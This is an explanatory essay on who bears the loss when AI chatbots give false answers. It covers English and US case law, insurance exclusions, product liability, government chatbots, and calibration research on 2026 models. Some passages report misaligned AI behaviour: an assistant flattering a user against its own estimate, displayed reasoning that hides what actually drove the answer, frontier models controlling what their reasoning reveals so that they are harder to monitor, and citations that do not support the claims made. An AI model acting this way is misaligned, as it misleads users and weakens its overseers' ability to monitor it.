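English judges also ask whether the loss is of the kind that the speaker's duty was meant to prevent. Lord Hoffmann gave the standard illustration in *SAAMCO* (1996), a case about careless property valuations. A mountaineer asks a doctor about his knee, and the doctor carelessly tells him it is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have skipped, and is hurt in an accident unrelated to the knee. He would not have been on the mountain without the doctor's mistake, but the doctor does not have to pay for the injury.

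The UK Supreme Court applied this idea to much harder facts in *Khan v Meadows* (2021). A woman asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly reassured her. Her son was born with haemophilia and, unrelated to it, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia. The court awarded her the £1.4 million cost of the haemophilia but not the cost of the autism, because she had asked only about haemophilia. The two together would have come to £9 million.

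The companion case, the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), concerned accountants. A small lender had bought interest rate swaps, contracts that protect against changes in interest rates, to go with its long-term mortgages. From 2006 its auditors wrongly advised that it could use "hedge accounting", which kept swings in the swaps' value out of its accounts. The auditors realised their mistake in 2013. The corrected accounts showed that the lender had less capital than its regulator required, and it paid over £32 million to get out of the swaps early.

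Two lower courts had held that this loss fell outside the auditors' duty. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the advice was meant to establish whether the society could run this business within the capital rules, and that the loss arose because it could not. Judges can check their answer by asking whether the listener would have suffered the same loss if the advice had been correct, but the court said this test is secondary to the purpose of the advice.

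Suppose a seed company's chatbot wrongly tells a farmer that a variety of bean survives frost. She plants it, but would have planted something else on higher ground if she had known the truth. If frost kills the beans, the company may have to pay. If a flood destroys them first, the company probably won't have to pay, because the flood would have destroyed frost-proof beans too. Human advisers and their clients often argue years later about what the advice was for. With a chatbot, the log usually shows this, and a user who never mentioned her real purpose will find it hard to prove later.

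### The listener's own share

Under an English statute of 1945, a judge can reduce damages by a fair share if the person who relied on the statement was also careless. Stevens & Bolton report the Taskforce's example of an AI system that suggests a route across "soft, tidal sands". The driver follows it knowing it is hazardous, the vehicle gets stuck, and the claim is for the cost of recovering it.

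This is an easy case for a reduction because the driver knew about the danger. It is harder to judge a driver new to the area who sees wet sand but trusts a system that has been right on 200 earlier journeys. The Taskforce would consider a reduction where it is obvious that an AI error would have serious consequences. The danger of driving into the tide is obvious, so on that approach this driver should probably have stopped too.

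The Taskforce expects reductions more often in business disputes. A&O Shearman's examples are a user who ignores the instructions or warnings supplied with a system and one who does nothing when the first errors appear. In the Manchester case, the society lost half its damages because it had pursued the business too ambitiously and bought swaps that did not match its mortgages.

Judges divide a loss by comparing how blameworthy each side was and how much each contributed to the damage, and they tend to choose round percentages. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal settled on reducing damages by 25% for people whose injuries a seat belt would have prevented entirely and by 15% for those whose injuries it would have made less severe. Judges have no set percentages for AI users, but over time they could develop similar figures for people who ignore a chatbot's contradictions.

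Reducing the damages is usually a fairer response to a listener's carelessness than rejecting the claim. A court that finds a duty can deduct for carelessness and leave each side with part of the loss. In *Steel v NRAM*, the lender received nothing because the court found no duty. A company that knowingly deceives its customers cannot ask for a deduction, because the House of Lords ruled that out for deceit in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002).

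### When several wrong answers cause one loss

A listener normally has to prove that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. That proof can fail when several careless people contributed to the same loss, because each can blame the others. English law therefore sometimes accepts proof that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya explain that this covers cases where nobody's contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own, and that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle not to apply it to AI. According to Mandagere, it applies only if the damage came from several wrongdoers and would not have happened without their combined conduct.

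In the Taskforce's example, as Shoosmiths report it, people run one waste plant and an AI system runs another. Both plants carelessly discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge was enough alone, removing either one would have prevented the harm, so both plants meet the ordinary test and the example doesn't quite need the special rule. The rule would be needed if there were three plants and any two discharges were enough to cross the threshold.

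The same thing can happen with answers. A café owner wants to build a terrace on the pavement and asks three chatbots, run by her landlord, her trade association and her builder, whether she needs a licence. All three carelessly say no, so she builds it, though two such answers would have been enough to persuade her. The council makes her tear it down. Each business can argue that she would have built the terrace without its answer, so all three escape liability under the ordinary test. A material contribution test would let her recover. Three human advisers working independently would seldom make the same mistake, but three chatbots could, because they may well run on the same model.

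The Taskforce also mentions *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers with cancer caused by asbestos needed to prove only that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman point out that the courts have not extended this rule beyond personal injury, so it is unlikely to help a listener who lost money.

### Contracts between the companies

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions about which company in an AI system's supply chain pays for a loss. A developer can promise that the system will perform in a certain way (a warranty) or promise to repay the deployer for certain losses (an indemnity). It can also cap what it will pay. California's AB 316 stops companies from escaping liability by blaming the AI system, but still lets them divide the cost by contract.

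Deployers are often in a weak position in these negotiations. A&O Shearman call the companies that build products on someone else's model the "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers compensation that they cannot recover from the developer. Suppose a travel company pays £6,000 a year for a model, and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. If the chatbot misstates a refund rule to 4,000 customers who lose £50 each, the company owes £200,000 and can recover at most £6,000.

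An English deployer without a useful contract can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but the court can do so only if the developer is also liable to the listener. The Taskforce doubts that a developer makes any statement to the users of another company's chatbot, so the travel company might have no claim beyond its contract.

### Dividing a loss of £50,000

An importer of garden furniture asks a freight company's chatbot whether wooden crates need a heat-treatment certificate. The chatbot wrongly says they don't. Officials hold the crates at the port, and the importer misses the start of the season and loses £50,000. But the ship had also broken down on the way, and that delay alone would have cost the importer £20,000. The chatbot's answer therefore caused £30,000 of the loss.

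Before the crates left, the supplier had emailed the importer to ask about the certificate, and nobody replied. A judge deducts 25% from the remaining £30,000 because the importer ignored this warning sign, which leaves £22,500. Taking 25% off the full £50,000 before subtracting the £20,000 would leave only £17,500, and would penalise the importer for a breakdown it could not have prevented.

Suppose the developer is also liable to the importer, because it knew that its model misread customs tables. The judge divides the damages 70 to 30, so the freight company pays £15,750 and the developer £6,750. If the contract between the freight company and the developer caps the developer's share at £5,000, the freight company pays £17,500. The importer bears £27,500 in either case, because that contract does not change what the importer can claim.

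| Situation | Importer bears | Freight company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 split | £27,500 | £15,750 | £6,750 |
| Developer's share capped at £5,000 | £27,500 | £17,500 | £5,000 |
| Developer owes the importer no duty and has promised the freight company nothing | £27,500 | £22,500 | £0 |
| Freight company is insolvent, developer is liable | £27,500 | £0 | £22,500 |

The last row follows from an English rule that lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any wrongdoer liable for the same damage. The developer would then have a claim against the freight company, but an insolvent company can rarely pay. American states differ on whether a defendant must cover another wrongdoer's share.

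### What insurers will pay for

The freight company would probably hope that its insurer pays. For years most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers absorbed AI-related losses like any others. According to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*, coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers have begun to end this practice. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wordings, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.

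Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use this wording or their own version by April. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-year. A filing lets an insurer use a clause, so the figure does not show how many businesses have the exclusion in their policies.

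The exclusion matters less for false answers about money, because general liability policies seldom covered a customer's purely financial loss anyway. It could remove cover from a clinic whose chatbot gives dangerous advice or a business whose chatbot defames someone. An airline that misquotes a fare, or the freight company in the example, would normally rely on professional liability insurance. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that some insurers now exclude AI-generated output from those policies too, while others add clauses that expressly cover listed AI risks. A business can therefore hold several policies and still have no cover for a claim.

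A new kind of policy may fill part of the gap. Cowbell, an American insurer, will offer standalone AI cover to smaller businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). An "inaccurate or unsafe" output can trigger the policy, which can pay for correcting the output and notifying the people who received it. The announcement lists customers' claims for injury and property damage from relying on AI output, but doesn't mention purely financial loss. The list is not exhaustive, so a business that runs a refunds chatbot would need to check the full wording before buying to see whether the policy covers such losses.

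Lyons explains that insurers are nervous because one fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims, and because they have few past losses to base a price on. An insurer of human advisers can expect their mistakes to be mostly unrelated, so a bad year for one adviser usually doesn't mean a bad year for the others.

### Liability for defective products

Product liability can shift a loss without proof of carelessness. The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. AI systems placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes a system can bring it under the new ones.

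The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover pure economic loss, so neither Moffatt nor the importer could recover their losses under it. Mishcon de Reya note that the EU has dropped a separate AI Liability Directive. Europeans who lose only money through a false answer still depend mainly on national law.

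Winters, the pastor with blood clots, would be in a better position in Europe. The manufacturer could not use a contract term to escape liability. A court could order it to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refused. A court could also presume a defect if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and Winters had shown that a defect was likely.

The patient would still have to show that a false answer is a defect in the software. The Directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was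 separate from the physical paper. A developer will argue that an assistant's answer is information too. But the assistant's function is to produce answers, so a false answer is more closely tied to the product than the advice was to the printed paper. The patient should therefore have a better argument than the reader did, though no court has yet decided the point.

English law is narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods, and the Taskforce thinks it will generally cover AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. A pill dispenser that announces the wrong dose could make its manufacturer strictly liable, while an app that announces the same wrong dose probably would not. This difference is hard to justify to the person who took the pills. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, is reviewing how the Act should treat software.

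### When the government gives the wrong answer

A person who gets wrong information from a government may have fewer rights than a customer who gets it from Air Canada. Charles Richmond, a retired welder for the US Navy, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. Before taking extra work as a school bus driver, he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit. The office described a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date form. He lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993.

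The US Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress provides, and Congress had not provided a pension for someone who earned as much as he did. The majority worried that if wrong advice could entitle people to payment, officials could change the law by misdescribing it, and agencies might stop giving advice. A negligence suit would also have failed, because the statute that allows such suits against the federal government excludes claims arising from misrepresentation.

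If *Richmond* were applied to a chatbot, a citizen would bear the whole loss even if they had acted reasonably throughout in relying on it. If an official system wrongly tells a taxpayer that a grant is tax-free, the taxpayer still owes the tax. The court's fear of unauthorised changes to the law is more compelling when one system answers millions of people, but the unfairness to those it misleads also matters more.

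The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant asks users questions and tells them, for example, whether income is taxable. In a 2020 article, the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argued that it presents the law as simpler than it is, which can lead people to take inaccurate legal positions. According to Hollingsworth (2025), in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*, they want the government to review the system's answers and waive penalties for people who follow its advice. The proposal is modest because the taxpayer would still pay the tax. It would also be fairer to people who can't afford an accountant, since those who can already have a recognised way to avoid a penalty.

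California offers more protection than that. Its Department of Tax and Fee Administration excuses tax, penalties and interest that result directly from its own mistaken advice, but only if the advice was in writing. In August 2025 it gave its telephone staff a generative AI system that drafts answers from the department's reference materials. Staff review each answer and read it out, so the taxpayer has nothing in writing and bears the risk that the answer is wrong. The state had announced that the system would also support live chat, which leaves a written record, but the department told Hollingsworth that taxpayers would not receive the system's answers in writing. Employees who tested the system worried that newer colleagues would not notice wrong or incomplete answers.

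A taxpayer with a lot at stake can ask the department for a written opinion, though getting one may take a long time. The department could solve much of this problem by emailing callers the answer that its employee has just approved. Perhaps it doesn't do so because it would then have to honor the answer.

The same problem arises when a city's chatbot gives wrong advice, often with a third person's rights at stake. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and telling landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both were illegal. An employer who followed that advice would still owe the workers their tips. The workers had not misled anyone, and it would be wrong to make them pay for the city's mistake.

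The employer would also struggle to recover the money from the city. New York's courts let people hold a city to its officials' mistakes only in rare cases. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city mistakenly approved a tower taller than its zoning rules allowed. The state's highest court let the city revoke the permit, partly because a diligent developer would have discovered the mistake. The owner eventually had to remove the top 12 floors.

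English law gives citizens somewhat more protection. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), the High Court accepted that it could be unfair for the tax authority to go back on a clear and unqualified statement to a taxpayer who had disclosed all the relevant facts. The taxpayers lost because they had not received such a statement. A chatbot's answer could meet the standard if the user described the situation fully and the system answered without reservation, but a notice that its answers are only general guidance would probably defeat the claim.

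## What an AI answer must offer before reliance on it is reasonable

The rule in *MFK* does not require the tax authority to have had good grounds for its answer, because taxpayers can usually assume that it did. Someone who asks a general AI assistant about tax can't make that assumption.

Court decisions, mostly about human advisers but occasionally about chatbots, support seven conditions that an AI answer must meet before a person may reasonably rely on it. The support is stronger for some conditions than for others, and no court has set out such a list. The conditions matter most when a system answers questions outside its deployer's business. Moffatt, by contrast, could reasonably believe an airline about its own fares without knowing how its chatbot worked.

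### What "I think" implies

AI assistants often begin an answer with "I think" or "it seems". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the best authority against a company that argues such an answer is only an opinion, which the listener accepts at their own risk.

Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing home residents. When it sold shares to the public, it wrote in the required registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under a statute that makes a company liable for a misleading registration statement even if nobody meant to deceive.

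The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that it may not be. But a reader may also take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker reached it. Investors would expect a company that says it believes it is obeying the law to have made some serious legal inquiry. If it had never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement could mislead even if the directors believed it. The company does not have to mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the funds had alleged an omission of the right kind.

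In a footnote to the judgment that is especially useful for AI, the U.S. Supreme Court notes that a chief executive who says he believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse seems to have investigated more closely than one who says he believes there are enough to meet demand. Language models easily produce precise figures. If an assistant writes "I think you have 14 days to appeal", the user will suppose that the number has a basis, and "I think" does not correct that impression if it has none. According to the Court, a company can avoid the problem by giving the basis of its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is.

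Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the majority had read too much into the words "we believe". In his view, a client who relies on a lawyer's opinion also relies on the lawyer's judgment about how much research is enough, so an expert's honest opinion implies only that the expert thought the research was sufficient. People roughly know what a lawyer does before giving an opinion but have no such shared idea about an AI assistant, so this objection has some force for AI. But Scalia's account depends on somebody having judged how much research the question deserved, and perhaps nobody did for a particular chatbot answer.

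A court could confine *Omnicare* to registration statements, because the case interpreted a securities statute and the majority stressed that investors expect more care in those documents than in casual remarks. But the reasoning is much older than the statute, and the majority cited an English case, *Smith v Land and House Property Corp* (1884), in support. The sellers of a hotel had described its occupier as "a most desirable tenant", although he paid his rent late and under pressure. The Court of Appeal held that the sellers, who knew far more about him than the buyer did, had implied that they knew facts to justify the description.

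### The seven conditions

| What the answer should offer | How far courts have stated it | A test a developer could run |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion against the system's own best estimate | Stated for human speakers; inferred for AI | Measure the model's confidence on a neutral question, repeat the question with a user who wants a particular answer, and count the changes |
| Confidence that matches accuracy in the field concerned | Inferred | Compare stated confidence with results, separately for each subject |
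| Limits of competence and date | Partly stated, in cases about chatbots | Ask questions beyond those limits and count the answers that mention them |
| A basis the listener can inspect | Partly stated, as one way to keep an opinion from misleading | Open every source and check that it supports the claim |
| Questions when facts are missing | Inferred from rules for human advisers | Delete the decisive fact from a question and count how often the system asks for it |
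| Disclosure of paid influence | Stated for investment advisers; inferred for AI | Swap the sponsor's name with a rival's and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Correction of known errors | Stated for parties negotiating a contract; inferred for AI | After a repair, repeat the reported question in many different wordings |

These seven conditions are reasons to believe an answer, and a user needs more of them as the stakes rise. A question about how long to boil an egg needs almost none, and a claimant does not have to prove all seven. Users can see for themselves whether some conditions are met, such as whether an answer gives a source or the system takes follow-up questions. They can't see whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that condition helps them only if the developer or an outside tester publishes test results.

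The first condition, which comes from the law of fraud, is that the speaker believes what it says. A speaker who states something as fact while believing it false has lied, and under *Omnicare* every opinion also asserts that the speaker holds it. In law the speaker is a company, so a court would look at what people at the company knew. But a developer can measure something in a model that works rather like a belief. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave its own answers lower probabilities, it made more errors and was more likely to decline to answer if it had the option. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to decline as to answer.

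A developer can find out whether its assistant asserts things to which the model assigns a low probability. The most likely cause is a user who plainly wants a particular answer, as Dela Torre allegedly did when she asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. If the model would have given a neutral questioner a 20% chance that the lawyer was gaslighting her, but the assistant told her "yes, you are right", the company will find it hard to call that an honest opinion.

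### Calibration, calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, says it is 90% confident in each, and gets 780 right. Its accuracy is 78%, so it is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

The gap between the assistant's stated chance of error and the true one can change what a sensible user does. Suppose a user would lose $1,000 by acting on a wrong answer and can pay $150 for a check that would certainly catch the mistake. At the stated 10% chance of error, the expected loss is $100, so the check is not worth buying. But the true chance is 22%, which makes the expected loss $220, so the user should have bought it. The user calculated correctly from a wrong figure that the company supplied.

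An assistant's overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy in one field. Suppose 500 of the questions were about train fares and the assistant got 490 right, while the other 500 were about visas and it got only 290 right. The total is still 780, but the assistant was 8 points underconfident about fares and 32 points overconfident about visas. With $1,000 at stake, checking an answer is worth $20 for a fare and $420 for a visa. The condition therefore refers to accuracy in the field concerned, and a single figure for the whole assistant is poor evidence that anyone was right to trust it about visas.

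Researchers summarise such gaps in two main ways. To calculate the first, expected calibration error, they sort answers into bands by stated confidence, such as 80% to 89%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. The result depends on how they draw the bands, and it can miss errors that cancel out within a band, as the visa example shows.

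The Brier score doesn't require grouping answers into confidence bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. The assistant above, which stated 90% confidence but was right 78% of the time, scores 0.78 × 0.01 + 0.22 × 0.81 = 0.186. If it had stated 78% every time, it would have scored 0.1716. The difference, 0.0144, is the square of the 12-point gap. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

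Besides good calibration, users need an assistant's confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. An assistant that answered 78% of a set of questions correctly and said "78%" about every answer would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but would not help users decide which answers to check.

### A score that rewards admitting ignorance

Under ordinary test scoring, a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

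If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost 1 point, and 0.9 makes it cost 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

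The confidence threshold fits the legal question well because it can vary with the stakes. Someone choosing a film might set it at 0.5, while someone asking whether two drugs interact might want 0.99. An auditor can also raise the threshold and check whether the remaining answers become accurate enough, without asking the model for a probability. However, the scheme treats all errors alike and cannot detect when a user's question differs slightly from the one they meant to ask.

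Turning the proposal into a working model has been difficult. An earlier team trained a model with these penalties at many thresholds, but it behaved much the same at all of them. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why. The training method compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by how widely those scores vary. Most groups of answers had at most two different scores, and with two scores the division cancels out the size of the penalty. The model could learn that an error was bad but got almost no signal about how bad. He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training so that the largest penalties would not dominate it.

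Raising the small model's threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still below the 90% the user had asked for. Out of 1,000 questions, the stricter setting would produce about 97 wrong answers instead of 259, but also about 140 fewer right ones.

*I-CALM* (2026) takes a simpler approach, stating the payoffs in the prompt and leaving the model unchanged, which even a deployer without access to the model could do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a broader approach, training models to give a probability with each answer and adding the Brier score to the reward. Both accuracy and calibration improved, whereas training on right and wrong alone can make calibration worse.

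### How well calibrated models were in 2026

In some 2026 tests, the confidence that models stated was clearly unreliable, and its reliability varied a great deal between models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a short quiz on reading charts and asked how confident they were. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. A user would have seen almost the same confidence from both, although Gemini was wrong more than five times as often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and answering correctly 97.1% of the time.

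Sánchez also gave six models questions about a folder of invented financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with many irrelevant ones added. Every model became less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.2% to 67.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 82.9% to 78.9%. On questions that needed five linked look-ups in the full folder, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. There were only 41 questions, and an audit showed that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded the answers, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The general drop is more believable, so a developer who tests an assistant on only the relevant files will probably overestimate how well it handles a customer's real folder.

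*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* reports a more extreme result from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. Over the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while an estimate of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. Its estimates were therefore useful for deciding which problems to try first, but not as probabilities. Forecasting research is much harder than judging a finished answer, so this result is weak evidence of how far to trust the same model on a tax question.

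ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models that newer ones have since replaced. Two of them tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score a person would expect from guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25% each time. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost as good as the best models, despite getting only 70.5% of the answers right. The volunteer mostly knew when they were guessing.

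A model's published hallucination rate can be very different from the share of questions it gets wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields including law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67 (correct answers minus incorrect ones), so it must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions. But Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which gives the same model a rate of about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. A model that knows very little can have a low rate if it nearly always admits when it doesn't know the answer.

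For someone reading an answer, the most useful figure is the share of answers given that are wrong, which for Fable 5.2 is about 12 in 91, or 13%. Everyday questions should produce fewer errors, because the test questions are deliberately hard and the testers had removed those that had become too easy. A company that advertises any of these percentages should still explain which one it means.

Williams adds that such results go out of date. Developers can change a model without changing its name, and the law also changes. A tool that lawyers have tested on one state's law may also do badly on another's. A developer that wants people to rely on its figures would have to repeat the tests for each version and each field.

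### What listeners take from the wording

Most assistants don't attach a percentage to their answers, so users have to infer confidence from how the answers are written. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured each model's internal confidence in its answers to general knowledge questions, then showed people the answers with explanations and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

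The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their ordinary wording did not convey. This is a strong point for a claimant, because a developer who could easily have conveyed that doubt will find it hard to argue that the user should have guessed it.

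The wording an AI uses to express uncertainty also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People still followed some wrong answers even when the AI used first-person phrases.

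These phrases help only if they are limited to answers the model is uncertain about. If an assistant opened every reply with "I'm not sure, but", the phrase would become another general warning.

Yao would turn this into a legal duty. Under his proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a system that gives advice on a consequential decision would have to show its confidence, its sources and the limits of its competence. A developer that hid these would commit the equivalent of negligent misrepresentation, while a user who saw them and went ahead would share the blame. The proposal divides responsibility sensibly, but no court has adopted it. It also assumes that the displayed confidence is accurate. If an assistant displays 98% confidence but is right 84% of the time, it has disclosed its confidence, but its user is arguably worse off than if it had displayed nothing.

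### Sources and displayed reasoning

A citation lets the listener check the answer if the source supports it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Nearly half of its complete answers contained at least one such statement. Current assistants are better at searching, but Google's overviews in the Munich case had the same fault in 2026.

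People also trust citations without opening them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) found that adding citations to answers increased people's trust even when the citations were random. Trust fell among those who checked them. A citation that doesn't support the answer is therefore worse than none, because it makes people more confident without giving them good reason to be.

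Sánchez argues that agents should supply a "receipt" for each claim, tracing it to the document that supports it. A list of sources at the end of an answer doesn't show which source supports which claim. If an assistant writes that a lease allows subletting and that the deposit is refundable, the tenant needs to know which clause supports each statement. Receipts make checking quicker, but the tenant can't learn from them about a clause that the assistant failed to find.

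The reasoning that many assistants display before an answer may not supply the basis that *Omnicare* asks for, because it can leave out what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning often gave some other justification for the answer.

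The problem persists in newer models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still finds visible reasoning useful for catching dangerous behaviour. For users, displayed reasoning is worth reading for mistakes, since a wrong step is a good reason to distrust the answer. A sound-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, for the same reason that it may not satisfy the independent-review rule for medical software.

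### Answers that another program can check

In mathematics, a listener can sometimes avoid relying on the speaker. Lean is a computer language in which people and AI models can write proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how often its author is wrong. Khaitan and colleagues required a Lean proof for each of the nine problems that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved, so the model's terrible forecasts were no reason to doubt its proofs.

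The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one people care about. In two further problems, the researchers' wording left out conditions, and the model's answers depended on those omissions. One version allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The researchers did not count these answers because they were correct for the problems as written but did not answer the questions mathematicians had asked.

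They guarded against this by having one model translate each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical English and another compare the result with the original. On an early draft, the comparison showed that one theorem was missing a condition and would have had no content without it. Lean's library also lacks some of the concepts that the harder proofs need, so those proofs assume a few named geometric facts. Readers can see exactly which facts these are, while most human experts don't make their assumptions this clear.

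Few everyday questions have answers that a program can confirm. No program can confirm, for example, that a landlord has behaved unreasonably. But many questions to a business have an official answer in a database. An airline's chatbot could fetch the refund rule from the system that decides refunds and show it word for word, so that the customer relies on that system rather than on the model's memory. A developer can often help its users more by making answers checkable in this way than by making the model slightly better calibrated, because users can then check an answer with almost no effort.

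### Limits, missing facts, payments and repairs

Courts have come closest to stating the third condition in cases about chatbots. In *Walters*, OpenAI was helped by the fact that ChatGPT had told Riehl its limits during the session, and the Hangzhou court expected specific warnings on high-risk subjects. The first requirement in *Neonatology*, that the adviser be competent in the subject, supports the same condition. A useful statement of limits names the subject and the date, for example "my information on these benefit rates is from March". Such a statement is not enough on its own, since ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read the document and later summarised it anyway. A developer should test whether the assistant keeps to the limits it states.

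Some human advisers have a legal duty to ask for missing facts. FINRA, which regulates American securities firms, has a rule requiring them to use reasonable diligence to learn a customer's finances, aims and tolerance for risk before recommending an investment. No court is known to have imposed a similar duty on a chatbot. An assistant can also ask too many questions, such as ten before explaining how to renew a library card, so a sensible test also counts unnecessary questions.

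The authority on paid influence is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). An investment adviser bought shares shortly before recommending them in its newsletter, then sold them when the price rose. The US Supreme Court held that the adviser had to tell its readers about this, even without proof that it intended to harm them or that they lost money. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that earns a commission on the insurance policy it recommends, because users can allow for the commission only if they know about it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test labelled advertisements in ChatGPT and said that they would not influence its answers. Outsiders could test that claim by comparing recommendations with and without the advertiser.

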